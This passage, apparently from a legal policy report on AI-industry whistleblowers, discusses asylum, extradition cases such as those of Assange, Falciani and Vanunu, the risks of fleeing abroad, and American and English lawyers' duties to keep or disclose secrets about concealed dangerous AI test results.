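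The result would depend on who had hidden the failure. If officials had ordered the laboratory to hide it, the disclosure would challenge the government, as Grava's did. The best evidence would be a threat that mentioned politics, such as police telling the engineer's parents that their child was helping hostile foreign forces. If a private company had deceived the officials as well, the case would look like Lkhagvasuren's. The engineer could still argue that Beijing treats AI as a national priority and may see any public warning as an attack on its policy. The engineer would need evidence of that reaction, because American judges won't assume it.

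Applicants must also normally file within a year of arriving in the United States, although the law excuses some people whose circumstances have changed or who had a valid visa until recently. The engineer should therefore see an immigration lawyer before publishing, and certainly before losing the job that supports the visa.

If the engineer missed the deadline, they could still ask a judge not to send them to China. This protection, called withholding of removal, requires proof that persecution is more likely than not. It doesn't lead to permanent residence, and the government may still send the person to a third country.

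In earlier years, Chinese applicants won asylum more often than applicants of most other nationalities. But judges now deny 94% of claims overall, so the engineer could meet every condition in the definition and still be denied asylum.

### Advice to flee to Russia

Some people in AI safety have nevertheless proposed helping insiders to flee. A project description on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, tells readers to assume that a whistleblower with classified information does best by breaking American law and escaping to "a country like Russia". It gives Snowden as the example. The *US govt whistleblower guide incomplete draft*, posted on the forum LessWrong, says that he is the only recent leaker of American secrets to have avoided prison, and that historical data favour leaving the American sphere of influence. A commenter objected that one case is an anecdote and that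 Snowden had not originally planned to stay in Russia.

The commenter is right on both points. The draft's claim about prison is also wrong, since David Petraeus received probation rather than prison for sharing secrets with his biographer. But he was a famous general, and an ordinary employee should not expect the same leniency.

Exile may well have been better for Snowden than an American prison, since the three original charges against him carried up to 30 years in total. But he has now spent more than 13 years in Russia, while Daniel Hale, who leaked far fewer documents, received a sentence of less than four years. Someone who leaked one document about a dangerous model would be closer to Hale's position, and might spend more years in exile than they would in prison after pleading guilty.

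Fleeing abroad could also defeat the purpose of the warning. Snowden denies giving files to Russia, but anyone who arrives there with knowledge of a frontier model should expect Russian intelligence to seek that knowledge. An AI researcher who feared a reckless race between governments could end up helping one of them catch up. Handing over a model's design could turn a safety disclosure into economic espionage, and opponents could more easily dismiss the original warning as foreign propaganda.

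The advice makes even less sense for most AI insiders, because they have no classified information. If the example tester flew to Moscow with the missing test result, they would give up their job and any realistic chance of reinstatement under SB 53 to avoid a prosecution that nobody has threatened. They could instead send the same document to California's attorney general, and the act would protect that disclosure if they reasonably suspected a breach of it.

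## Extradition and the treatment of leakers who go abroad

Leaving the country doesn't end a criminal case, because prosecutors can ask the new country to extradite the person, which means formally surrendering them to stand trial or serve a sentence. Extradition applies only to crimes, so an insider abroad faces little risk of it unless prosecutors bring charges. A developer can't use it to bring back a former employee it is suing.

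### How a request proceeds

International law imposes no general duty to extradite, as UNHCR's *Guidance Note on Extradition and International Refugee Protection* (2008) explains. Most duties come from treaties, and each state follows its own procedure. An American request to a treaty partner usually goes through these steps:

1. Prosecutors obtain a charge and an arrest warrant, and the US government sends a request to the other government. In urgent cases it can ask for the arrest first and send the full papers later.
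2. Police arrest the person, and a judge decides whether to grant bail.
3. A court checks whether the request meets the conditions in the treaty and in national law. It normally doesn't decide whether the person is guilty.
4. If the court approves, a minister or the government makes the final decision.
5. The person can usually appeal. If the appeals fail, American officers collect them.

After extradition, the United States can generally try the person only for the offences that the other state agreed to. In some countries, a court's refusal to extradite is final. In Spain, for example, the government can't extradite someone after a court has refused, according to Jimenez García and Martín Talavera (2026), in *Financial Crime 2026*.

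### Grounds for refusal

Under the rule of dual criminality, a state extradites people only for conduct that is a crime in both countries, usually one punishable by at least a year in prison. Courts tend to compare the conduct rather than the name of the offence, so an American charge of trade-secret theft could match a British charge of fraud.

Many treaties also have an exception for political offences, which began as a way to protect failed rebels. Espionage and treason are the classic examples, because they are directed at the state. Someone who leaked government secrets therefore has a better claim to the exception than someone who took a company's files. A related rule bars extradition when the request was made to punish someone for their political opinions. It can cover any charge, but the person has to show that this was the requesting government's purpose.

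Human-rights law forbids extraditing people to face torture or, in Europe, the death penalty or a flagrantly unfair trial. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain could not send a murder suspect to Virginia, where he might spend years on death row. Britain extradited him after the United States promised not to seek the death penalty. Governments often overcome human-rights objections with promises of this kind, known as diplomatic assurances.

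Some countries also refuse to extradite their own citizens. Germany's constitution allows Germans to be extradited only to other EU states and international courts, and Jimenez García and Martín Talavera describe a similar general rule in Spain, subject to treaties. Britain has no such rule, and in 2023 it sent the software entrepreneur Mike Lynch, a British citizen, to California to face fraud charges. A jury acquitted him the following year.

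### Asylum and extradition are separate decisions

A state that rejects an insider's asylum claim can't extradite them unless another state asks and no ground for refusal applies. Even someone who isn't a refugee has protection from being sent to a country where they would face torture. But a rejected applicant may lose the right to stay, and the host state can then deport them without an extradition request. If Germany deported an American, it would normally send them to the United States, where police could arrest them on arrival.

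Defeating an extradition request does not give someone asylum. The person may still have no permission to live or work in the country that refused to extradite them.

Refugee status blocks extradition to the refugee's own country, with narrow exceptions for people who endanger the host state. UNHCR advises host governments to give that country's assurances no weight, because the host government has already found that the refugee has good reason to fear persecution there. An asylum seeker has the same protection until the claim and any appeal are over.

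A request from a different country can still succeed. If Germany recognised a Chinese AI engineer as a refugee, it could not send the engineer to China. It might still extradite them to the United States for stealing an American developer's trade secrets, provided that the US would not send them on to China.

### Julian Assange

Assange was a publisher rather than an insider, and had never worked for the US government or promised to keep its secrets. His organisation, WikiLeaks, released secret American military and diplomatic files that Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, had given it in 2010.

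Julian Assange entered Ecuador's London embassy in June 2012, after British courts approved his extradition to Sweden, where prosecutors wanted to question him about alleged sexual offences. He denied the allegations and feared that Sweden would extradite him to the United States. Ecuador let British police arrest him in April 2019, and Sweden dropped its investigation that November. By then the United States had charged him with 17 counts under the Espionage Act and one of computer misuse. Linklaters' *A Win for One* puts the combined maximum sentence at 175 years.

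| Date | Who decided | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | District Judge Vanessa Baraitser | Refused extradition | American prison conditions would probably drive him to suicide |
| December 2021 | High Court | Reversed her decision | The United States gave assurances about how it would hold him |
| June 2022 | Home Secretary Priti Patel | Ordered extradition | She found no legal bar |
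| March 2024 | High Court | Delayed extradition and asked for further assurances | He might lose free-speech protection, suffer at trial as a foreigner or face the death penalty |
| May 2024 | High Court | Let him appeal | The assurances on free speech and nationality were not good enough |

Baraitser refused to extradite Assange because British law bars extradition when a person's mental condition would make it "oppressive", a test quoted in the High Court's *USA v Assange* (2021). She rejected almost all his other arguments. She found that the alleged acts would also have been a crime in Britain, which satisfied the dual criminality requirement (Polden, 2021, *Court refuses to extradite or release Assange*).

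The treaty between Britain and the United States forbids extradition for political offences, but this didn't help Assange. The High Court's *Assange Press Summary* (2024) explains that Parliament had removed the exception from British law, and that an individual can't enforce the treaty in court. The judges also rejected his claim that the request was punishment for his opinions. The prosecutor had sworn that it was not, and Assange did not accuse him of lying.

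Assange had more success with an argument about nationality. The prosecutor had said he might argue at trial that foreigners have no protection under the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech. When the judges asked for an assurance, the United States promised only that Assange could try to rely on the amendment. The judges accepted a separate US promise not to seek the death penalty.

No court heard the appeal, and Britain never extradited Assange. In June 2024, under a plea deal, he pleaded guilty before an American judge on the Pacific island of Saipan to one count of conspiring to obtain and disclose national defence information. She sentenced him to the 62 months he had already spent in a British prison, and he flew home to Australia.

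An AI insider could use little of this defence. An American would not need the argument about nationality, and an employee who promised to keep secrets has a weaker claim to free speech than a publisher who didn't. The argument from suicide risk depends on the person's health. It succeeded for Lauri Love, a British man accused of hacking American government networks. OPB's *UK judge refuses US extradition of WikiLeaks founder Julian Assange* (2021) mentions his 2018 case. The judges in Love's case also thought Britain was a more suitable place for a trial, and a Google DeepMind employee who had acted entirely in London could argue the same.

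### Hervé Falciani

Falciani is the closest parallel in the private sector. He was an IT worker at HSBC's private bank in Geneva who copied the records of tens of thousands of customers, many of whom were allegedly evading tax. In 2008 he took the data to Lebanon, according to The Local. Swiss prosecutors said he went there to sell it, which he denies. He then moved to France and gave the data to the authorities, who shared it with other governments.

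Switzerland issued an international warrant for Falciani in 2009. The German broadcaster DW reports that France did not act on it and instead prosecuted tax evaders. Falciani is a citizen of both France and Italy, and France generally does not extradite its own citizens. He lost that protection when he went to Barcelona in 2012, and Spain jailed him for several months.

Spain's National Court refused in 2013 to extradite Hervé Falciani, the HSBC tax whistleblower, to Switzerland. IBTimes UK's *Switzerland Fails in Bid to Extradite HSBC Tax Whistleblower Herve Falciani* lists the Swiss accusations, including industrial espionage and breach of trade secrecy, which an AI developer might also allege against a leaker. The judges held that the alleged acts were not crimes in Spain on the facts of the case. They reasoned that a bank could not use secrecy rules to protect suspected illegal activity,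 according to Fox News (2015), and they thanked Falciani for his help.

A Swiss court convicted Hervé Falciani in his absence in November 2015 of aggravated financial espionage and sentenced him to five years in prison. Switzerland then made a second extradition request so that he would serve the sentence. Spain's National Court refused again in September 2018, saying that it had already decided the matter and that the Swiss offence "differs substantially" from the nearest Spanish ones, such as disclosing secrets (The Local's *Spain rejects extraditing ‘Swiss Leaks’ Hervé Falciani* quotes the ruling). KSL, an American news site, reports that the judges also found he had revealed no secrets, because he had shared the information only with authorities.

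Falciani's data exposed suspected crimes and went to officials. An employee who sent the EU's AI Office proof that a developer had broken the AI Act would be in a similar position, but one who gave a newspaper evidence of a danger that broke no law would not. Falciani's data also helped governments collect unpaid tax. The rulings do not show that this influenced the judges, but few AI safety disclosures would be worth money to the country deciding the case.

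### Mordechai Vanunu

Israel abducted Mordechai Vanunu instead of seeking his extradition. He had worked as a technician at Israel's secret nuclear site near Dimona and photographed it before losing his job in 1985. The next year he took the photographs to *The Sunday Times* in London, which concluded that Israel had a large nuclear arsenal. An Israeli agent posing as an American tourist befriended him and persuaded him to fly with her to Rome, where other agents drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. After a closed trial for treason and espionage, he served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement.

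An illegal seizure doesn't always prevent a trial. In *United States v. Alvarez-Machain* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed the prosecution of a doctor whom men working for American drug agents had kidnapped in Mexico. Assange's lawyers cited evidence that the CIA had planned to kidnap him from the embassy. Baraitser concluded that the evidence was unrelated to the extradition request and did not prove that he would be in danger in the United States. The High Court saw no arguable error in that conclusion.

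Nothing suggests that the United States would abduct someone over an AI test result. Vanunu had exposed one of Israel's most closely guarded military secrets, and his case is 40 years old. A Chinese engineer has more reason to worry about pressure outside the courts. In 2023 a New York jury convicted three men over a harassment campaign meant to make a former Chinese official return from New Jersey to China.

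### Life abroad

Waiting for an extradition decision can be worse than the likely sentence. When Spanish police arrested Falciani in April 2018, a judge freed him the next day but made him give up his passport and report to the court every week, according to International Adviser's *Swiss Leaks whistleblower dodges latest extradition bid*. Assange, whom the British courts considered likely to flee, spent five years in prison. Daniel Duggan, a former American marine pilot accused of helping to train Chinese military pilots, has been in custody in Australia since 2022. He lost another appeal against extradition in April 2026, according to Report's *Австралийский суд одобрил экстрадицию экс-пилота США Даггана в Соединенные Штаты* (2026). Linwei Ding was sentenced to just under a year for stealing Google's AI secrets, so an engineer who fought extradition from custody could easily be held for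 longer than that.

Defeating an extradition request in one country doesn't protect a person in another. Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen whom American prosecutors accuse of stealing Covid-19 research, was beyond their reach in China. Lyskawa (2026) reports in *Chinese Man Extradited from Italy Over COVID Data Theft* that Italian police arrested him at a Milan airport in July 2025 and that Italy extradited him the following April. Xu says the prosecutors have the wrong man. An exile therefore has to check the extradition law of every country they visit, even if they only change planes there. Israel has barred Vanunu from leaving the country since his release in 2004, and has jailed him again for talking to foreigners without permission.

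Exiles depend on the host government's goodwill, which may end when the leader changes. Ecuador gave Assange asylum under Rafael Correa. Under his successor, Lenín Moreno, it cut off Assange's internet access, imposed rules on his behaviour and finally let police into its London embassy to arrest him.

Even famous leakers who go abroad can have money problems. Edward Snowden earned millions of dollars from a memoir and paid speeches, but in 2020 an American court awarded the government more than $5 million of it because he had not submitted the material for official review. Assange's supporters had to raise about $520,000 for the chartered flight that took him to Saipan and Australia. An unknown tester would have no book deal and no large group of supporters to pay such bills.

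The host may also use the exile for its own purposes. In 2014 Snowden appeared by video on President Vladimir Putin's televised question session and asked whether Russia carried out mass surveillance. Putin said it did not, and Russian viewers saw a famous critic of American spying introduce the denial. Snowden later wrote that he had wanted to put Putin's answer on the record so that journalists could challenge it. Spain arrested Falciani in 2018 while it was pursuing Catalan separatists who had fled to Switzerland, which led to speculation that he might be exchanged for them. Spain's government denied any connection.

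### How little the cases can prove

Few well-documented leakers have gone abroad, and none of them worked in AI. No AI employee appears to have faced an extradition request over a safety disclosure. Prosecutors may have no interest in such cases, or it may be that nobody has yet fled after a leak serious enough to bring charges.

Nobody can estimate the chances of extradition from so few people, especially when their jobs and destinations differed so much. Famous cases are also unusual, since a leaker who goes home quietly and pleads guilty gets much less attention than one who spends years in an embassy. Spain's two refusals to extradite Falciani came from the same court on the same facts, so they provide little more evidence than one refusal would.

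### Would an AI employee face extradition?

The law of the country concerned is a better guide than these cases. Suppose American prosecutors charge two engineers with trade-secret theft. One took a frontier model's design to start a rival company. The other gave a newspaper a dangerous test result, along with some technical detail, and received nothing in return. (Without an intended economic benefit, the second charge would be weak in the United States too.)

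| Where the engineer goes | Took a design to start a rival | Gave a newspaper a test result |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Extradition likely, unless the engineer is German | Doubtful, because German law may excuse the disclosure |
| United Kingdom | Extradition likely | Uncertain, because the conduct may not match a British crime |
| A country with no US treaty | Unlikely unless that government chooses to cooperate | Unlikely unless that government chooses to cooperate |

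Germany punishes people who take or disclose trade secrets for their own gain, for someone else's benefit or to harm the company. The basic maximum sentence is three years in prison, which is enough for extradition under Germany's treaty with the United States. But German law permits a disclosure that exposes unlawful conduct or other misconduct and is suited to protecting the public interest. If a court thought hiding the test result was misconduct, the engineer would have committed no crime in Germany, and dual criminality would block the request. If the company had simply judged a risk differently from the engineer, the exception might not apply.

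Germany does not extend its own citizens' protection from extradition to other Europeans. For instance, it extradited Dominik Rydz, a Polish citizen accused of sexual assault in Michigan, to the United States after police arrested him on a trip to Germany (EIN Presswire's *United States Secures the Extradition from Canada, Colombia, Germany, Honduras, Kosovo, Israel*).

England has no general crime of stealing trade secrets. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it. The engineer with the rival company could still have committed fraud by abusing a position of trust. Prosecutors would find it harder to fit that offence to the other engineer, because it requires dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. They might have a stronger case if that engineer had opened files without permission,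 which can be a computer crime in both countries. Before trial, the United States needs to give a British court only the kind of information that would justify an arrest warrant, not proof of the offence.

A country with no extradition treaty may still hand someone over under its own law, or deport them, if its government sees an advantage. If it refuses, the person may be safe while they stay there. Ali Alzabarah, a former Twitter employee accused of helping Saudi officials identify critics, left the United States before prosecutors could charge him. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that in October 2026 prosecutors cited his departure when they asked a judge to keep another engineer in jail.

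That engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, is a Saudi citizen accused of hiding a recording device at OpenAI's offices. He has pleaded not guilty, and nobody has described him as a whistleblower. *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (Constantin, 2026) cites a court filing showing that he had a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for a flight a few days after his arrest. His lawyer replied that he also had an interview for American citizenship in November. Judge Alex Tse ordered him held, saying that once he left there would be "no getting him back".

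Five weeks later, Tse released him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. By then, prosecutors had said they knew of no evidence that he had committed espionage or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. The lack of a treaty can therefore hurt someone who never leaves the country. If the example tester came from a country that doesn't extradite its citizens, booking a flight home after a leak could give prosecutors a reason to oppose bail, even if the tester only wanted to see their family.

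## What lawyers may, must and must not report

A lawyer advising an insider and a lawyer working for the AI company may both learn about a danger there. Both must keep their client's secrets, but only the insider's lawyer keeps secrets for the insider.

Each American state sets the rules for its own lawyers. Most have adopted some version of the Model Rules published by the American Bar Association, a national lawyers' organisation. The Model Rules are binding only once a state adopts them, and California's rules are much stricter about secrecy than the Model Rules are.

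### The insider's own lawyer

Attorney-client privilege is a rule of evidence that normally prevents a court from forcing a client or lawyer to reveal a confidential conversation in which the client sought legal advice. The lawyer's duty of confidentiality is wider. The State Bar of California's *Chapter 1. Lawyer-Client Relationship* (2018) explains that this duty covers whatever a lawyer learns through representing a client, from any source, even when no court is asking for the information. If a colleague told the example tester's lawyer about a second concealed test, that conversation might not be privileged, but the lawyer would still have to keep it confidential.

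Both protections can begin with the first consultation, before the client hires the lawyer. A careless client can lose the privilege. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeals court held that an employee's emails to her lawyer weren't privileged because she had sent them from a work computer that her employer had warned her it could monitor. The tester should use a personal phone and account.

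The privilege also doesn't cover conversations in which a client seeks help with a crime or fraud. Wilks points out that in California this exception doesn't remove the lawyer's duty of confidentiality. A court could therefore order the lawyer to testify about such a conversation, but the lawyer couldn't volunteer it to the police.

### Advising a client who wants to leak

A California lawyer must not help a client do something the lawyer knows is criminal, fraudulent or against any other law, whereas the Model Rules forbid help only with crime and fraud. The difference matters because giving a trade secret to a newspaper may be unlawful without being a crime.

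The lawyer may still explain the consequences of any plan. The State Bar of California distinguishes between analysing the law and recommending ways to commit a crime "with impunity". A lawyer may tell the tester that sending a model's design to a newspaper could lead to a lawsuit, but may not explain how to get around the company's monitoring software. Lawyers may even advise on the consequences of breaking a law as a protest, and can help the client make a protected disclosure instead.

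A California lawyer does not have to report a client who plans to leak, and nearly always must not. As Daily Journal's *When confidentiality meets crime* notes, California's confidentiality rule states only one exception. It covers a criminal act that the lawyer reasonably believes is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Publishing a test result would not qualify, but publishing working instructions for a biological weapon might, if doing so were a crime. Even then the lawyer may stay silent, and before reporting should try to dissuade the client if that is reasonable.

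Other states protect clients' confidences less. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.6* lets a lawyer reveal a client's crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to cause someone substantial financial harm, but only if the client has used the lawyer's services to further it. According to the Kansas 16th Judicial District's *1.6 Client-Lawyer Relationship*, lawyers there may reveal any crime a client intends to commit.

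New Jersey is the main exception. Under New Jersey Courts' *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2020), a lawyer must tell the authorities about a planned criminal, illegal or fraudulent act that is likely to cause death, serious injury or substantial financial harm. A New Jersey lawyer whose client was about to publish a frontier model's weights might have to report the client. An insider should therefore ask the lawyer which state's rules apply before describing a plan.

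Illinois and North Dakota require lawyers to reveal information to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury, whoever causes it and whether or not it involves a crime. If an insider told an Illinois lawyer about a model that was about to kill people, then decided not to report it, the lawyer might have to. But the threshold is high. In *Disclosure of client confidential information to prevent reasonably certain death* (2017), the Illinois State Bar Association advised a lawyer that a client's heroin addiction alone didn't require disclosure, because the danger was too remote and uncertain. A few worrying test runs in a closed environment would almost certainly not require it either.

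### Privileged and classified documents

The tester's files might include an email asking the company's lawyer whether to publish the test result. The privilege in that email belongs to the company, so the tester can't waive it. In *Clark v. Superior Court* (2011), a former VeriSign executive had given his lawyers privileged company documents. A California appeals court upheld an order removing the law firm from his case because its lawyers had read more than was needed to see that the documents were privileged. An insider should describe such a document to their own lawyer in general terms before sending it, so that the lawyer can decide how to handle it.

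Attorney-client privilege doesn't make it lawful for a client to give classified documents to a lawyer who has no clearance and no official permission to see them, and a lawyer who kept them could also face prosecution. The client can usually begin with an unclassified description, and the lawyer can then ask the agency for access, which it may refuse.

### The company's lawyer

A company lawyer's client is the company. Working for OpenAI does not make a lawyer the representative of Sam Altman, even if Altman gives the instructions, or of the researchers. An executive who asks the lawyer to keep a test result from the board is asking the lawyer to hide it from the people with the highest authority over the client.

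Employees often misunderstand who holds the attorney-client privilege in internal investigations. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), lawyers for a pharmaceutical company had questioned its managers about suspicious payments to foreign officials. The Supreme Court held that the answers were privileged, including those from junior employees. But the privilege belonged to the company, so a company can give prosecutors an employee's answers without the employee's consent.

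Lawyers therefore usually begin such interviews with a warning. In the sample script in Matthews and Rossi's *Materials for PLR Presentation*, the lawyer tells employees "I do not represent you personally" and asks them not to discuss the interview with others unless the company authorises it. That request resembles the statement for which the SEC fined KBR in 2015, but includes no threat of dismissal. A safer script would add that employees may still report violations to the authorities.

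*Upjohn* protects what an employee tells the company's lawyer but not the underlying facts. A tester who describes a test result to a company lawyer can still report the same result to the attorney general. If the tester's interests may conflict with the company's, the Model Rules bar the company's lawyer from giving the tester any legal advice except to find another lawyer.

### Reporting up and reporting out

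Reporting up means taking a concern to the client's highest authority, usually the board of directors. Reporting out means telling someone outside the client.

Under Model Rule 1.13, a lawyer must report up within the company after learning that someone there is breaking the law, or intends to, in a way likely to injure the company substantially. The lawyer doesn't have to report if it isn't necessary in the company's interest, for instance because a manager misunderstood the law and accepts the lawyer's correction. California imposes a similar duty.

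A lawyer normally has no duty to report a danger to higher authority within the client organization if it involves no violation of law. The State Bar of California says decisions about policy and operations belong to the client, even if they involve serious risk, but a lawyer may still take an important matter to the board.

If the board refuses to stop a clear violation, Model Rule 1.13 lets the company's lawyer report it outside the company to prevent substantial injury to the business. The rule is designed to protect the company rather than the public, so deaths caused by a model would count only because they would also hurt the company, for example through lawsuits. The permission also excludes information that lawyers get while investigating an alleged violation for the company or defending the company against such an allegation, although those lawyers may know the most. California's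 version of the rule doesn't allow outside reporting on this ground, and neither does Washington, D.C.'s, as the D.C. Bar describes it.

Lawyers for listed companies have further duties under Part 205, which the SEC adopted after the Enron scandal. The table compares the three sets of rules.

| Situation | Model Rule 1.13 | California's Rule 1.13 | Part 205 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is breaking the law in a way likely to injure the company substantially | Must report up | Must report up | Must report up if there is evidence of a material violation |
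| The board won't stop a clear violation | May report out to protect the company | Must not report out on this ground | May tell the SEC to prevent substantial financial harm to the company or investors |
| The company is taking a serious but lawful risk | May tell the board | May tell the board | No duty |

### How Part 205 works

The SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003) cover lawyers who deal with the SEC on a company's behalf or advise on documents the company will file with it. They would not normally cover a lawyer who handles only office leases.

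A material violation can be a serious breach of securities law, a breach of a director's duties to the company, or a "similar" breach of any other federal or state law. It is unclear whether a misleading safety report under SB 53 would be similar enough, but leaving the same information out of a document for investors could breach securities law directly.

The lawyer needs credible evidence strong enough that a competent lawyer could not reasonably deny that a violation was likely. The procedure is then as follows:

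1. The lawyer must immediately tell the company's chief legal officer, or both that officer and the chief executive. If this would be futile, the lawyer may go straight to the directors.
2. The chief legal officer must look into the evidence and, unless there was no violation, take all reasonable steps to make the company respond appropriately.
3. If the company does not respond appropriately within a reasonable time, the lawyer must tell the board's audit committee, its independent directors or the whole board.
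4. If the response is still inadequate, the lawyer must explain why to the people who received the report.
5. The lawyer may tell the SEC, without the company's consent, to prevent a violation likely to cause substantial financial harm, to stop the company from lying to the SEC, or to repair such harm if the company used the lawyer's work to cause it.

A junior lawyer can satisfy the duty by telling a supervising lawyer, so a concern may never reach the board if the supervisor fails to act. The junior lawyer may take the concern further in that case but doesn't have to. The SEC can discipline lawyers who break these rules, but the rules give investors no right to sue them.

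Part 205 applies as soon as a company files a registration statement to sell shares to the public, even before the statement takes effect. OpenAI's lawyers could therefore have these duties before its other staff gain protection under Sarbanes-Oxley.

### A concealed test result in San Francisco

Suppose a lawyer at an unlisted developer in San Francisco learns that managers deliberately left a dangerous test result out of a report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The omission probably breaches SB 53. If it is likely to injure the company substantially, the lawyer must report it to someone higher in the company. SB 53 fines are at most $1 million per violation, which would hardly hurt a large developer, but a public scandal or a lawsuit by the attorney general could.

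The lawyer must not help prepare another misleading report. If the board insists on one, the lawyer may have to resign, and must then make sure the board knows about the resignation. The lawyer may also be allowed to warn someone outside the company, depending on whether a crime is involved and how likely deaths are.

The table shows how each state's rule on client secrets applies to the same scenario, in which the client hasn't consented, disclosure is necessary to prevent the harm, and nobody faces substantial financial loss.

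| What the lawyer reasonably believes | California | Model Rule 1.6 | New Jersey | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths are possible but unlikely | Must not report out | Must not report out | Must not report out | Must not report out |
| Deaths are reasonably certain, but nobody is breaking the law | Must not report out | May report out | Must not report out | Must report out |
| Deaths are reasonably certain because of an unlawful act that isn't a crime | Must not report out | May report out | Must report out | Must report out |
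| Deaths are reasonably certain because of a planned or continuing crime | May report out | May report out | Must report out | Must report out |

California and New Jersey require only that death or serious injury be "likely", a lower standard than "reasonably certain". But California's exception is narrow because it also requires a crime. The American Bar Association's commentary, quoted by the Oregon State Bar, gives the example of a client who accidentally releases toxic waste into a town's water supply. The Model Rules would let the lawyer warn the authorities if people who drank the water might become fatally ill. A California lawyer couldn't do so unless a crime was also involved.

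Concealing the result could itself be a crime, as knowingly hiding a material fact from a federal agency often is. But California's exception covers only future and continuing crimes, so it doesn't apply if the false report is finished and the danger has passed. The crime must also be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A lie on a form usually isn't likely to do that, unless it allows the release of a model that will.

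A little-known California law, Section 387 of the Penal Code, might help the lawyer. Under it, managers commit a crime if they conceal certain serious dangers in a product instead of reporting them to the state's workplace-safety agency, so a continuing failure to report could satisfy the requirement of a crime. However, the danger must fall under some agency's regulatory authority, and it is uncertain whether a court would apply the law to an AI model.

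If the exception applies, the lawyer should tell only people who can prevent the harm, and only what they need to know. That could justify an anonymous warning to a regulator, but is unlikely to justify a newspaper interview.

### What happens to lawyers who blow the whistle

Roger Balla worked for Gambro, which sold kidney dialysis equipment in Illinois. In 1985 he told its president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale of dialysers that didn't meet federal safety standards. Gambro dismissed him, and he reported the dialysers to the Food and Drug Administration, which seized them.

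In *Balla v. Gambro* (1991), the Illinois Supreme Court held that an in-house lawyer couldn't sue his former employer for retaliatory discharge. The judges reasoned that the public didn't need such lawsuits for protection because Illinois lawyers already had to report threats of death or serious injury. They also feared that companies would be less frank with lawyers who could sue them. Lawyers could therefore lose their jobs for making reports that they could be disciplined for withholding. Illinois's later Whistleblower Act doesn't expressly exclude lawyers, but a company could still cite *Balla* to contest a lawyer's claim.

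California lets company lawyers sue over some dismissals. Andrew Rose had worked for General Dynamics for 14 years when it dismissed him. He said the reasons included his objection to the company's failure to investigate the bugging of an office and his warning that its pay policy might be illegal. In *General Dynamics v. Superior Court* (1994), the California Supreme Court held that a company lawyer can sue if dismissed for doing what the ethics rules require. A lawyer dismissed for conduct that the rules merely permit has to show that an employee who wasn't a lawyer could have sued over the same conduct, and that a specific rule or statute allowed the lawyer to depart from confidentiality.

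The court added that a judge must dismiss the case if the lawyer can't prove it without breaching privilege. Judges can reduce this problem by sealing documents and limiting who sees them. But a lawyer whose best evidence is a confidential conversation with an executive may still have no usable case. Section 1102.5 has a similar weakness, because its exception for trade secrets also covers lawyer-client privilege.

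Sanford Wadler, general counsel of Bio-Rad, a Californian maker of laboratory equipment, did much better. In early 2013 he told the company's audit committee that he suspected bribery in China. An outside law firm found no evidence of it, and Bio-Rad dismissed him that June. The company produced a critical performance review dated April, but computer records showed that it was created in July, after he had gone.

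The judge let Wadler use privileged information that he needed to prove his claims, reasoning that Part 205 overrode California's stricter confidentiality rule. In 2017 a jury awarded him $2.96 million in lost pay, which Dodd-Frank doubled, and $5 million in punitive damages. In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad* (2019), the Ninth Circuit threw out the Dodd-Frank award because he hadn't reported to the SEC, and sent his Sarbanes-Oxley claim back because the jury instructions were faulty. He kept nearly $8 million under California law.

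His success may be hard to repeat because Bio-Rad was a listed company, the suspected bribery was a crime, and the review with the false date was unusually strong evidence. A lawyer dismissed by an unlisted developer after warning about a lawful danger would have none of these advantages.

### Should lawyers have to report AI dangers?

California could drop the requirement of a crime from its exception to lawyers' duty of confidentiality, or go further and make disclosure compulsory, as Illinois has. One argument for a wider duty is that company lawyers review safety reports and help answer regulators' questions, so they may be able to prove a deliberate omission that a tester only suspects. Since many AI dangers involve no crime, California's present exception will rarely apply to them. The State Bar of California justifies the exception by "the overriding value of life", a reason that applies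 equally to deaths that involve no crime.

Oddly, the current rules allow a Californian lawyer for a listed developer to tell the SEC about a fraud that would cost investors money, but forbid the lawyer to warn anyone outside the company about a lawful product that will kill people.

The main objection is that clients would stop telling lawyers the truth. The State Bar of California argues that secrecy encourages clients to talk frankly, even about embarrassing matters, so lawyers can steer them away from wrongdoing. If executives feared that a lawyer would report a bad test result, they might leave the lawyer out of the meeting. The company would then go without legal advice, and the public still wouldn't be warned. This could happen often at frontier developers, since they routinely test for dangerous capabilities and frequently find some.

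The main question is how much executives would hide from their lawyers, and there is little evidence about it. New Jersey has had mandatory disclosure by lawyers since 1984, and companies there still consult them. This shows the system can survive such a rule, but conversations that never took place are hard to count. Executives at listed companies already know that their lawyers may report some frauds to the SEC. They still need legal advice before filing a safety report, so they can't exclude lawyers from everything.

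Another objection is that lawyers can't judge the danger. Flatt argues in *Disclosing the Danger* that many states' rules could permit or even require lawyers to reveal clients' greenhouse gas emissions. AI raises a similar problem, because the harm may come much later and to people nobody can identify in advance. ISBA cites an authoritative summary of American law under which a lawyer may not warn the public about a product component that creates only a slight statistical risk of injury. A small chance of a catastrophe could mean more expected deaths than a near-certain accident, yet the usual test would let a lawyer disclose only the accident.

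A duty to report would make these judgements harder, since a lawyer could be disciplined for guessing wrong. Some lawyers would report too much, and others would avoid learning about test results. The case for permitting reports is stronger, because permission lets a lawyer act on clear evidence without punishing one who is honestly unsure. But lawyers might not use the permission if their employer can dismiss them for it, so California would also need to protect their jobs. If legislators want a duty, they could limit it to cases where a company deliberately conceals a result that the law requires it to disclose. The lawyer would then have to recognise an omission, without having to estimate the chance of a disaster.

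### England

English solicitors must also keep their clients' affairs confidential unless the law requires or permits disclosure or the client consents. They have no general duty to report a danger to life. Their regulator has accepted in guidance that preventing serious harm may justify a breach of confidence. A solicitor who discloses for that reason could use the guidance to argue against being disciplined, but might not succeed.

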